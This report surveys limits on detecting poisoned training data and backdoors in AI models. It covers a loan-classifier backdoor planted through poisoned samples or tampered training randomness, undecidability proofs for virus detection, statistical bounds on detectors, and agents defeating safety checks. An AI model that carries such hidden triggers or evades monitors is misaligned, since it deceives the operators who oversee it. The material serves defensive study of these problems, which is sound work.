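# Limits on Detecting Poisoned Training Data and Backdoors in AI Models

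## What poisoning and backdoors are, and what a detector is asked to decide

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in an AI model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects. A common way to plant a backdoor is to slip doctored examples into the model's training data, which is a form of data poisoning. Many organisations now run models that somebody else trained, or train their own on more data than anyone could read, so researchers have worked extensively on detecting backdoors and poisoned data. There is a smaller body of theory on how far any detector could succeed.

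*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to build software that decides loan applications. The software is a classifier: it takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and returns either "approve" or "refuse". Rather than writing rules by hand, Snoogle starts with training data, such as a large set of past applications, each labelled with the right answer. A training algorithm then adjusts a long list of numbers, the weights, until the classifier's answers mostly match the labels. Anyone with the classifier's file can read the weights, but no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "refuse people with unstable incomes". Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the weights' starting values, and this randomness will matter later.

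Before paying, the bank tests the classifier on applications it has held back. This is a good test of accuracy, and Snoogle would find it hard to cheat on, but it covers only the sorts of application that customers normally submit. Suppose Snoogle has arranged for the classifier to approve any application in which the last digits of the requested amount follow a secret pattern. Honest customers will rarely ask for such an amount by accident, so the held-back applications will rarely contain one, and the measured accuracy won't change. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells paying customers which digits to change to get the loan.

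The pattern of digits is the trigger. In the simplest version, Snoogle plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data. It adds invented applications that carry the pattern, all labeled "approve" regardless of income, and the training algorithm fits this regularity along with the genuine ones. Each invented application is a poisoned sample. An outsider who can get records into the training file could do the same, and poisoning a small share of the file may be enough.

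### Poisoning without a backdoor, and a backdoor without poisoning

Many poisoning attacks involve no trigger. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. In availability poisoning, the attacker only wants to make the model useless. In an early demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" messages full of words from ordinary mail, and it began to reject legitimate messages. Other attackers want a wrong answer on a few chosen cases, such as approving one applicant without changing anyone else's result. A backdoor works more broadly, on any application to which the attacker adds the trigger, but the attacker usually has to influence both the training data and the input at the time of use.

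Availability poisoning is usually much easier to detect than a backdoor because it is meant to lower accuracy, which any competent operator already monitors. A bank will notice, for example, if its classifier starts refusing good customers. A backdoor leaves accuracy figures unchanged. NIST lists a few poisoning incidents outside the laboratory, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016 and mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, but mentions no trigger in its accounts of them. Most of what is known about backdoors comes from models that researchers backdoored on purpose.

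A model can also have a backdoor when every training example is clean. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year programme on backdoor detection funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It lists two routes besides poisoned data. An attacker with access to the finished weights can edit them directly. In one study it describes, 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts were enough to backdoor a language model this way, often with success rates near 100%. An attacker can also alter the architecture, which is the layout of the computation that uses the weights. TrojAI excluded architecture changes on the grounds that a buyer can compare the layout with published designs.

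In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, Snoogle trains the classifier with exactly the algorithm the bank prescribed and the data it supplied, and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could therefore collect every application itself, check each row by hand, and still have no assurance about the classifier it gets back.

### Three questions, and what the inspector holds

"Is there a backdoor?" is too loose a question to build a detector for. Depending on who is asking, it becomes one of three.

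*Is this dataset poisoned?* The inspector is whoever assembles the data or is about to train on it. They have the training examples, sometimes along with a smaller set they know to be clean, and they can train trial models. They may want a verdict on the whole dataset or on each row, so that they can remove the bad rows. An accurate answer protects against outsiders who tamper with the data, but not against a dishonest trainer.

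*Is this model backdoored?* This is the buyer's question, and the one around which TrojAI built most of its tests. The buyer has a finished model and typically a few clean samples, but often no view of the training data. How much more they have depends on the contract. With black-box access the inspector can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, as a bank would if the classifier ran on Snoogle's computers. With white-box access they can read the model's full description, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues hand their white-box inspector the training data as well. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) spells out why a guarantee against white-box inspection is strictly stronger: whatever an inspector can learn by sending queries, an inspector who holds the weights can learn too. (Security papers often use the same two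 terms for how much the *attacker* knows. Here they always describe the inspector.)

The operator of a running model has to decide whether each incoming loan application carries a trigger, usually before the loan goes through. They have the model, the application and perhaps some clean samples for comparison. Their one advantage over the buyer is that any trigger is in the input they are inspecting, while the buyer has to search for it among all possible inputs.

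Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, rank the first two questions by difficulty. Someone with the training data can do at least as well as someone with only the model, because they could train the model themselves and inspect the result. This holds for the attacker the paper considers, who replaces some of the data and then lets a standard training procedure run. It fails when the trainer is the attacker. If Snoogle controls the random numbers used in training, the dataset is clean and any evidence is in the weights.

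The buyer's question also depends on what "backdoored" means. If it means that some small change to an input flips the model's answer, then many models that nobody has tampered with qualify, because ordinary classifiers have such inputs too, known as adversarial examples. Reese and colleagues also found models that had learned exploitable shortcuts from clean data, such as associating cows with grass, and they call these "natural" trojans. A network that keeps getting one category wrong may have a backdoor or may just be a poor network, and TrojAI's evaluators consistently had trouble telling the two apart.

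The theoretical work mostly avoids the problem by asking whether a model came from the honest procedure or the tampered one. This question is cleaner, but the same weights could in principle come from either procedure, so they may contain nothing that settles it. The inspector can only judge which procedure was more likely to produce them.

### Measuring a detector's errors

Two numbers measure how well a detector does this. The detection rate is the share of poisoned or backdoored items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate gives the distinguishing advantage, which measures how much better the detector is than guessing. The advantage is 0 for a detector that flags everything (1 − 1) and for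 one that decides by tossing a fair coin (0.5 − 0.5).

Even a detector with a respectable advantage can raise mostly false alarms when backdoored models are rare. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and one model in a thousand is backdoored. Among 1,000 models, it will flag on average about 50 clean ones and 0.9 backdoored ones, so more than 98% of its alarms are false. Pichler and colleagues observed in 2024 that the reported results for almost all published defences covered only backdoored models and left out the false-positive rate, which is a serious omission.

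How large can the advantage get? That depends on how different the two kinds of item are to begin with, and total variation distance measures this. For two probability distributions P and Q it is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event. When there are finitely many outcomes x, it works out as

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same outcome. Suppose, unrealistically, that the bank can see just one weight of the classifier, and only as low, middle or high. The probabilities are these:

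| Value of the weight | Honest training | Tampered training |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| middle | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| high | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The distance is ½ · (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. The bank does best by flagging the classifier when the weight is high. Its detection rate is then 0.3 and its false-positive rate 0.2, so its advantage is 0.1, the same as the distance. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) states that, in general, the best possible advantage for a detector with unlimited computing power equals the total variation distance. If honest and tampered classifiers are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ − ½ · 0.1, or 45%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

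A detector can do better with more evidence. If the bank had two classifiers that Snoogle had trained independently in the same way, it could flag the company when either weight was high. It would then catch a dishonest Snoogle 51% of the time and accuse an honest one 36% of the time, for an advantage of 0.15. Someone inspecting a dataset has many such draws, one for each row, while the buyer of a model usually has only one. In practice a single draw is the entire list of weights, and nobody can write out the table of probabilities, but the ceiling still applies.

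### Tests on known attacks and guarantees against all of them

Published detection rates come from experiments in which researchers backdoor some models, train others cleanly, and count how many the detector classifies correctly. Each rate measures one detector against the attacks tested, and it can depend on the attacks as much as on the detector. In TrojAI's early work on language models, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Reese and colleagues report that the models would complete the phrase after "mercury" alone, which made the backdoor very easy to spot, so the evaluators had to design subtler ones. A high score on the first backdoors would have been little evidence that a detector could find the subtler ones.

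A real attacker may also know which detector will be used. If the bank reveals that it checks for odd digits in the loan amount, Snoogle can move the trigger to the address field. An attacker who designs the attack around the defence in this way is called an adaptive attacker. NIST describes how researchers used this approach to get past 13 published defences against adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are a related but separate problem, but there is little reason to expect backdoor detectors to be exempt. Pichler and colleagues argue that detector designers should assume that the attacker moves last.

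Unlike a test result, a guarantee would bound one detector's errors against every attack in a stated class, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. An impossibility theorem shows that, for any detector, some attack in the class defeats it. No number of experiments can establish either statement. Experiments remain useful despite such a theorem, because a detector that some conceivable attack defeats may still catch most of the attacks that people actually attempt. Pichler and colleagues make this point about their own theorem. A guarantee covers only the stated class, so a bound that holds against outsiders who poison 1% of the data need not hold against a trainer who controls the random numbers.

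### Three meanings of "undetectable"

"Undetectable" can mean three different things in papers about backdoors. *Undecidable* means that no algorithm answers the yes-or-no question correctly for every possible program, though a detector could still be right about nearly every program it meets. *Statistically indistinguishable* means that the total variation distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored models is close to zero, so every detector has an advantage close to zero, however much computing power it uses. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves this for a class of deep networks, even when the inspector can read every weight. *Computationally indistinguishable* means that no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) has more than a negligible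 advantage. The two distributions may still be far apart, in which case a detector with unlimited time could separate them. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are undetectable in this computational sense, and the proofs assume that certain problems in cryptography are hard. The rest of this report uses "undetectable" only with one of these three names attached, because a fast method for solving those cryptographic problems could expose a backdoor that is only computationally hidden but would not affect the statistical bound.

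## Why no program can recognise every malicious program

Undecidability came into computer security through viruses, long before anyone backdoored a neural network. Fred Cohen (1984) argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program could examine other programs and pick out the viruses among them without error. Papers on AI safety still cite the result, but whether it also means that no tool can reliably find backdoors in models depends on how the proof works.

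### Cohen's contradictory virus

Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. A virus need not do any damage.

Suppose a perfect detector, D, exists. It takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns "virus" if the program would infect others and "clean" if it would not. Cohen builds a new program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), that contains a copy of D. When CV runs, it first applies D to its own text. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, and if D returns "clean", CV infects another program.

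Suppose D is a program meant to identify every virus without false alarms. Someone can build a program, CV, that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D returns "clean". If D returns "virus", CV is harmless and D has raised a false alarm. If D returns "clean", CV infects something and D has missed a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no perfect detector exists. Improving D doesn't help, because whoever builds CV can put the improved version inside it.

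Cohen also considered detecting viruses by watching programs as they run. His example was a compiler, which translates source code into runnable programs and can compile a new version of itself. That makes it a virus under his definition, though a legitimate one. It resembles a backdoor because it acts as a virus only on particular inputs. To tell a harmful run from a useful one, the watcher has to recognise the harmful inputs by their appearance, which is the original problem.

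*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, describes a small gap in Cohen's first proof that Franz Steinparz noticed in 1991. If the detector D is a virus, CV infects something just by running D, so D is right to call CV a virus. By then Cohen had published a second proof without this gap. It starts from the halting problem, which Alan Turing studied in the 1930s when he showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

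*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives an easy-to-follow version of this second proof. It takes any program P and makes it harmless by redirecting everything it writes to temporary copies of the files, which the system deletes afterwards. It then adds a step after P's last line that infects a file. The combined program infects a file if and only if P stops. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether P stops, for any P, and Turing proved that no program can do that.

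### Rice's theorem

The same proof works for behaviours other than infection, such as deleting a file or approving a loan. Henry Rice had already proved the general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Let C be a set of programs in which membership depends only on what a program computes, so that two programs giving the same output for every input are either both in C or both outside it. If at least one program is in C and at least one is not, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it belongs to C.

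The proof uses the same trick. Suppose that a program that never stops is outside C (if it is inside, apply the argument to the programs outside C instead), and pick any program B in C. Given a program P, build a new program T that first runs P and then runs B on T's input. If P stops, T computes what B computes, so T is in C. If P never stops, T never returns anything, so T is outside C. A program that could decide whether T is in C could therefore decide whether P stops.

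"Does this program ever approve an applicant with no income?" is a question of this kind, about what a program does, so no algorithm can answer it for every possible loan program. A simple text search, however, can check whether the program's text contains the word *approve*. Selçuk and colleagues list detecting hidden triggers in ordinary software among the undecidable problems. The trigger condition can be anything, including whether some other computation halts.

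Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, but two programs can return the same outputs while one of them also sends a customer file to a stranger. *Construction of Countably Infinite Programs That Evade Malware/Non-Malware Classification* (Liagkou, Nastou and colleagues, 2025) defines malware by the actions it performs, including sequences of actions that are harmless one at a time. Rice's theorem does not apply directly to that definition, so the paper uses the halting problem to show that detection is still undecidable.

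### A virus with no error-free detector

Cohen showed that every detector gets some program wrong. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White went further and showed that some viruses have no perfect detector, even one designed for that virus alone after it has been caught and studied. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) describes their construction.

Their virus, W, is a family of programs that produce one another. Each member contains a subroutine, which it applies to its own text when it runs. If the subroutine returns "true", the program exits. If it returns "false", the program spreads and replaces the subroutine in the new copy with a randomly chosen program. This can be any program, including any detector written for W.

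Any candidate detector C gives the wrong answer on the program that has C as its subroutine. If C flags this program, the program exits without spreading, so it is not a virus and C has raised a false alarm. If C clears it, the program spreads as a member of W, and C has missed a virus. Cohen needed a new program for each detector, but here a single virus defeats all of them. Selçuk and colleagues note that the argument also holds under a looser standard, where C must flag every member of W and clear every uninfected program but may return anything for other viruses.

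The impossibility result depends largely on the requirement that the detector raise no false alarms. A crude detector could catch every member of W by flagging every program built on W's pattern, whatever is in the slot. Its false alarms would be programs that have the same odd structure but never spread. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for such a program, so an antivirus company could accept these errors.

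### What the theorems leave open

A perfect detector has to be right about every program and always finish. Relaxing either requirement can make the problem solvable. For example, a tool may make only one kind of error, either false alarms or misses, or return "don't know" for programs it cannot classify.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study how undecidability limits the accuracy of filters on the output of a language model that can produce any finite string. A filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists exactly when the rule separating the two is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many strings, and a filter that lets nothing forbidden through also blocks infinitely many permitted strings. The average error could still be very small, because the model might almost never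 produce any of the misjudged strings. Amer and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem puts no positive lower bound on the average error.

A detector may also cover only a restricted class of programs. The proofs assume that the programs being checked can carry out any computation. Programs whose instructions never jump backwards cannot, because they always stop. Cohen's later paper, *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1987), lists systems without "general interpretation of information" among the few with any potential for protection from viruses. He thought they were of little practical interest, since people buy computers to run programs. A neural network that only sorts loan applications is much closer to this restricted kind of system.

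The proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with finite memory has finitely many configurations, so anyone could in principle simulate it until it either stops or repeats a configuration, in which case it will run forever. Evans gives the example of a very simple computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, or 131,072 bits. Its memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with nearly 40,000 digits. The halting problem is decidable for this computer, but there are too many states for anyone to decide it by simulation in practice.

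Even a much narrower version of the task can be hard. *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete* (Spinellis, 2003) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a program is a variant of one known virus of limited length that mutates as it copies itself. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the true-or-false variables in a logical formula can be set so that the formula is true.

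Spinellis builds a virus that tests the formula as it spreads. Each copy carries a flag and a counter whose binary digits give one setting of the variables. When the virus copies itself, it evaluates the formula at that setting, turns the flag on if the formula is true, and adds one to the counter. After 2^N copies it has tried every setting of the N variables. For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀" there are four settings, and the flag comes on at the third, where x₀ is false and x₁ is true. Suppose a detector must decide whether a program with the flag on and the counter at its maximum descends from the original virus. The program does only if some setting makes the formula true, so a fast and reliable detector would also solve satisfiability quickly.

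Spinellis points out that a detector can run in linear time if it ignores the flag and the counter and reports any program with this copying rule. It raises false alarms only on programs that look just like the virus but that the virus would never produce. NP-completeness describes the worst case for a detector that must never make mistakes, whereas commercial antivirus products do make some.

### How antivirus software copes

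The oldest method is to search files for a signature, a string of bytes found in a known virus. The sample virus in Cohen's 1984 paper begins with the line 1234567, and he gives a replacement for the "run" command that refuses to run any file that begins with it. He adds that an attacker who knows about the check can change the line to 123456. Searching for a fixed string is fast, taking at most N + M steps for a pattern of length M in a program of length N, and a scanner can do it before the program runs. Virus writers responded by encrypting the body of the virus under a changing key, or by rewriting its code with each copy, and vendors keep issuing new patterns.

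Other tools look for behaviour rather than fixed bytes. Selçuk and colleagues describe one that compares programs with templates such as "decrypts itself in a loop" or "sends mass mail". It found all 14 variants of two email worms, Netsky and Bagle, but missed all seven variants of a third, Sober, because the prototype couldn't follow calls into a Microsoft library. Another tool, MineSweeper, explores a program's possible paths and uses a solver to find the input that leads down each one. It found the trigger in every piece of real malware its developers tried, taking 2 to 28 minutes for each. Those are good results on an undecidable problem, but the test sets were small and nobody had designed the malware in them to defeat MineSweeper.

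A sandbox can run a suspicious program without first deciding whether it is malicious, because the program's actions there cannot do lasting harm. The temporary files in Evans's proof serve a similar purpose. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that observes a program's actions and blocks harmful ones could not be perfect. However, it is difficult to define harmful actions without also forbidding useful ones.

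An administrator can also keep a list of approved programs and check each file against a known-good copy, usually by comparing short digital fingerprints. This check is trivially decidable because it only tests whether two files are identical. Spinellis notes that it needs a clean system to begin with and cannot check software of unknown origin. A publisher's digital signature removes part of that difficulty, but the administrator must then trust the publisher.

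### A classifier is a finite table

None of the undecidability proofs applies to an ordinary image classifier. For example, a classifier might take a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels and return a digit from 0 to 9. Each of the 784 pixels is either black or white, so there are 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236. The network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each picture and then stops, so running it on every picture would give a complete table of its behaviour.

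With the table, the inspector could answer any precise question about triggers. Suppose the inspector wants to know whether some pattern in the top-left 3-by-3 corner makes the network output "7" whatever the rest of the picture shows. The nine pixels in the corner allow 2^9 = 512 patterns, and each pattern leaves the other 775 pixels free to vary. Checking every case takes 512 × 2^775 = 2^784 evaluations, one for each entry in the table. This procedure always finishes and always gives the right answer, but it is far too slow to use. A machine that checked 10^18 pictures a second would need about 10^218 seconds, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

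Cohen's construction fails here because CV has to run the detector on itself, and this detector evaluates the whole network 2^784 times. A network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic per picture cannot perform that many evaluations of itself.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies whether a method much faster than exhaustive checking could give the same guarantee for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. The inspector knows where the trigger would be, which values its pixels may take and which label it should force. The remaining pixels can take any real value, so the table of inputs is infinite, but the question is still decidable. The inspector must determine whether there exists a trigger such that every input carrying it gets the target label. Checking even one candidate trigger is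 a hard verification problem, comparable to certifying that small changes to an input never alter the answer, and the inspector must also search over the candidates.

Wurm proves that the whole problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, one level above robustness certification in the hierarchy that starts with NP. A polynomial number of calls to a robustness checker cannot solve it unless that hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists do not expect. This too is a worst-case result, and Wurm notes that such a problem may still have easy instances. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) presents a verifier for a related task. Given a trigger's shape and target label, it certifies a network as safe only if there is enough evidence, at stated error rates, that no such trigger reaches a chosen success rate.

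### Models that generate without limit or call tools

A language model produces each token (a word or piece of a word) from its context by a finite computation, like the digit classifier's. But the model then reads its own output and continues, and that loop can do much more than one step can. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) describes a setup in which a model appends tokens to the end of an unlimited sequence while its context window moves along. In this setup, with a suitable prompt and no change to its weights, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could carry out any computation that a computer can, by following 2,027 rewriting rules. Under those conditions, no algorithm can predict for every prompt whether the model will ever produce a given output.

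A simpler argument shows that the same limit applies to AI agents that use tools. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, model an agent as a fixed language model that can ask a computer to run programs. One of their agents requests an ordinary program and, once that program returns a result, requests a dangerous one. The agent does harm exactly when the ordinary program halts, so this is Evans's virus proof with an agent in place of the file. Checking each requested program in advance does not solve the problem, because Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether a program behaves like a known dangerous one. An agent with a code tool, a copy of the detector and access to its own weights could even carry out Cohen's contradiction directly.

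The objection is that deployed systems have limits. Operators cap the context, the number of tokens and the running time, and the hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Franco and Gershenson show that bounds of this kind make an agent's safety decidable, but PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and its complete problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) found a similar pattern for a simpler relative of today's language models, which reads a text and accepts or rejects it. It is undecidable whether an idealised version accepts at least one text. Capping the text's length or using fixed-width arithmetic makes the question decidable, but the worst cases can take exponential time or more.

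The objection seems right for deployed systems, but it helps little in practice. An agent that must stop after an hour cannot contradict a detector that needs a year to reach its verdict, but an operator cannot wait a year either. Limits on actions are more useful. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks every action before it happens can enforce a rule exactly if an algorithm can decide whether the actions so far break it. For example, a monitor that can read every address can enforce the rule "Never send mail outside the company" whether or not the agent has a backdoor.

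The diagonal argument applies to models only if the model being inspected can run the detector, or some other unlimited computation, and act on the result. Snoogle's loan classifier can do neither. The limits on the bank's inspection come from statistics and cryptography, and they hold even for a classifier that is just a finite table. The statistical limits don't depend on the hardness assumptions behind Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors. Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector designed without any knowledge of the attacker cannot work universally, except when the data can take very few distinct values.

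## Statistical limits on finding an unknown backdoor

Pichler and colleagues treat backdoor detection as a hypothesis test, in which someone sees some data and must say which of two processes produced them. Their attacker tampers with the training data and nothing else. Clean samples follow a probability distribution P₀, which covers labels as well as inputs. For the bank, P₀ gives the frequency of each combination of age, income, amount and decision among genuine applications. Poisoned samples follow another distribution, Pb. Without an attack, all N training samples come from P₀. With one, each sample comes from Pb with probability γ and from P₀ otherwise, so the training data follow the mixture

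P₁ = γ · Pb + (1 − γ) · P₀.

Suppose an attack is present with probability 0.5, and an inspector must decide whether there is one. The inspector's error, α, is the average of the false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed. The distinguishing advantage is 1 − 2α, so an error of 0.1 means an advantage of 0.8, and an error of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For most published defences, α can't be calculated because false-positive rates are not reported.

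### Four inspectors

The paper compares four types of inspector, who have more and more information.

| Type | What the inspector has |
|---|---|
| 0 | the trained model and some clean samples |
| 1 | the training data and some clean samples |
| 2 | the training data and the clean distribution P₀ |
| 3 | the training data, P₀ and the poisoned distribution Pb |

Any method that works for one type of inspector also works for the types below it in the table. An inspector with the training data can train a model and inspect it. An inspector who knows P₀ can draw as many clean samples as a method needs, and one who also knows Pb can ignore that knowledge. So if no method works for Type 2, none works for Types 0 and 1. Pichler and colleagues therefore prove their impossibility result for Type 2, even though the bank, which has only a finished classifier, is a Type 0 inspector.

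Statisticians solved the Type 3 problem long ago. The best rule is to flag the data when they are more probable under P₁ than under P₀. The paper's Lemma 1 gives the resulting error:

lowest error = ½ − ½ · TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ) ≥ ½ − ½ · γN · TV(P₀, Pb).

Here P₀ᴺ is the distribution of N independent samples from P₀. The inequality holds because mixing in a share γ of poison multiplies the distance by γ, and drawing N samples multiplies it by at most N. If 1% of the data are poisoned and TV(P₀, Pb) is 0.9, the inspector needs at least 89 samples to reduce the error to 10%.

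The lemma also shows that if Pb can be arbitrarily close to P₀, even an inspector who knows both distributions can only guess. To rule this out, the paper considers only attacks with TV(P₀, Pb) ≥ 1 − β, where β is small. This restriction makes the inspector's task easier, because poisoned samples must be very different from clean ones overall.

### The bound and its proof

Theorem 1 concerns a Type 2 inspector. Let |X| be the number of different samples that could possibly occur, which the paper calls the size of the alphabet. If a detector's error is at most α for every allowed pair of P₀ and Pb, then

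N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α)) ),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If |X| is infinite, the error is ½ for any number of training samples.

In the proof, all |X| samples are equally likely under P₀. The attacker randomly chooses a secret list of about β|X| of them and draws every poisoned sample at random from this list. The list covers at most a share β of the possible samples, so Pb is as far from P₀ as the theorem requires. To an inspector who doesn't have the list, samples drawn from it look exactly like samples drawn from all |X| possibilities, unless the same one comes up twice.

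Repeats are therefore the only evidence of an attack. As in the birthday problem, they are unlikely until N is close to √M, where M is the number of entries on the list. The chance of no repeat is at least exp(−N²/(M − N)), which gives α ≥ ½ · exp(−N²/(M − N)). Solving for N gives the theorem. This calculation averages over all possible lists, so at least one list must be as bad for the detector as the average. The idea is old in statistics. Onak (2009), in *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently*, calls it well known that about √n samples are needed to distinguish a uniform distribution on n values from one on a random half of them.

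Suppose a loan application consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, including the decision. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, ln(2α) is −1.609 and β|X| − 1 is about 104,857, so

N ≥ −0.80 + √(0.65 + 104,857 × 1.609) ≈ 410.

With fewer than about 410 applications, no detector can guarantee an error of 10% or less. If all the training data were poisoned, an inspector who had the attacker's list would need only one application. Flagging the data if that application was on the list would give an error of 5%.

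A bank can easily collect 410 applications, but the bound grows with the square root of |X|. For black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, |X| is 2⁷⁸⁴ and the bound is about 4 × 10¹¹⁷ pictures. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Pichler and colleagues calculate the bound for several well-known datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001:

| Dataset | Possible samples | Training samples needed (at least) |
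|---|---|---|
| LISA (traffic signs) | 256^307,200 | 10^369,904 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 256^150,528 | 10^181,252 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures) | 256^3,072 | 10^3,697 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256^784 | 10^942 |
| MNIST in black and white | 2^784 | 10^116 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^21.86 | 10^9 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10^13.51 | 10^5 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10^6.35 | 10^1 |

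The black-and-white figure is a tenth of the one above because β is a hundred times smaller. Only Iris is large enough to meet its bound, with 150 flowers against a bound of about 60. A version of the bound also applies to an operator deciding whether a single incoming input carries a trigger.

Meeting the bound does not guarantee success. The paper's Theorem 2 describes a detector that succeeds by counting how often each possible sample occurs and comparing the counts with P₀, but its guarantee requires a number of samples that grows roughly with the square of |X|. Older results need far fewer samples. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) reports that about √n/ε² samples are enough to tell whether data come from a known distribution on n values or from one at least ε away. In this setting ε is γ(1 − β), so by this formula a tenfold drop in the share of poison raises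 the number of samples a hundredfold. Pichler and colleagues' bound does not include γ, so it may greatly understate how hard it is to find rare poison.

### How much a worst case proves

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show that any particular detector fails on real photographs. The proof treats every arrangement of pixels as equally likely, so nearly all the clean "digits" are random noise. Real digits make up a tiny part of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures. A smaller set of pictures would not by itself make detection practical, though. If only 10⁵⁰ pictures could occur, all equally likely, the same argument with α = β = 0.1 would still require about 4 × 10²⁴ samples.

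A more serious limitation is that the proof does not require the poisoned samples to do any harm. They are ordinary samples from a secret list, and a model trained on them need not learn a trigger. A real attacker has to teach the model something, which may leave evidence other than repeated samples.

The paper gives one small example in which the poison changes the classifier. The clean data are two clusters of points in a plane, one for each label. The detector projects the points onto a fixed line, after adjusting for their labels, and uses a standard test to check whether the results have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line can shift points and flip their labels without changing this distribution. When half of the 150 samples were poisoned, the classifier's decision boundary moved, but the test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24). The attack defeats one simple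 family of detectors, and it works only because the attacker knows which line the detector uses.

Pichler and colleagues call the design of universal detectors "an exercise in futility". A detector can work only with an assumption about the data or the attack. *RPP* (2026), for example, proves that its detector catches a poisoned sample whenever the trigger and the classifier meet certain conditions. In statistics more generally, *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas, 2016) gives tests that need far fewer samples for most natural distributions than in the worst case.

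### Out-of-distribution detection

A Type 1 inspector has clean samples and must decide whether the training data come from the same distribution, a task called out-of-distribution detection. This task is *learnable* for a set of distributions if some method gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error, given enough clean samples and no out-of-distribution examples. Pichler and colleagues prove that a Type 1 inspector with enough clean samples can do almost as well as a Type 3 inspector, who knows the attack, if and only if the task is learnable for whole training sets.

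Out-of-distribution detection is often not learnable. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no method works for all distributions, and that detection can be unlearnable even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data never overlap. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the second result by dropping the restrictions on the detector and allowing the number of samples to depend on the distribution.

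An inspector may be unable to identify poisoned records even if they never overlap with clean ones. Suppose a clean record can be any number between 0 and 1 except a single value, and an attacker's record is always that value. An inspector who judges records one at a time can collect clean samples forever without learning which value is missing.

Detection is easier when every foreign record is more than a known distance τ from every possible clean one. The inspector can then accept anything within τ of a clean sample and reject the rest. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works given enough clean samples, and that the number needed can be fixed in advance if the clean data also lie within a region of known size. They get similar results when the probability density of either kind of data is sufficiently smooth. Poisoned images are unlikely to be separated from clean ones by such a gap,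 because a small sticker, for example, changes only a few pixels. Many filters therefore look for a gap in the network's internal representation of the images instead.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

All these results depend on there being a difference between "clean" and "poisoned" data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no such difference exists without assumptions. Classical statistics can detect contaminated data because it assumes that the clean data have a known form, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

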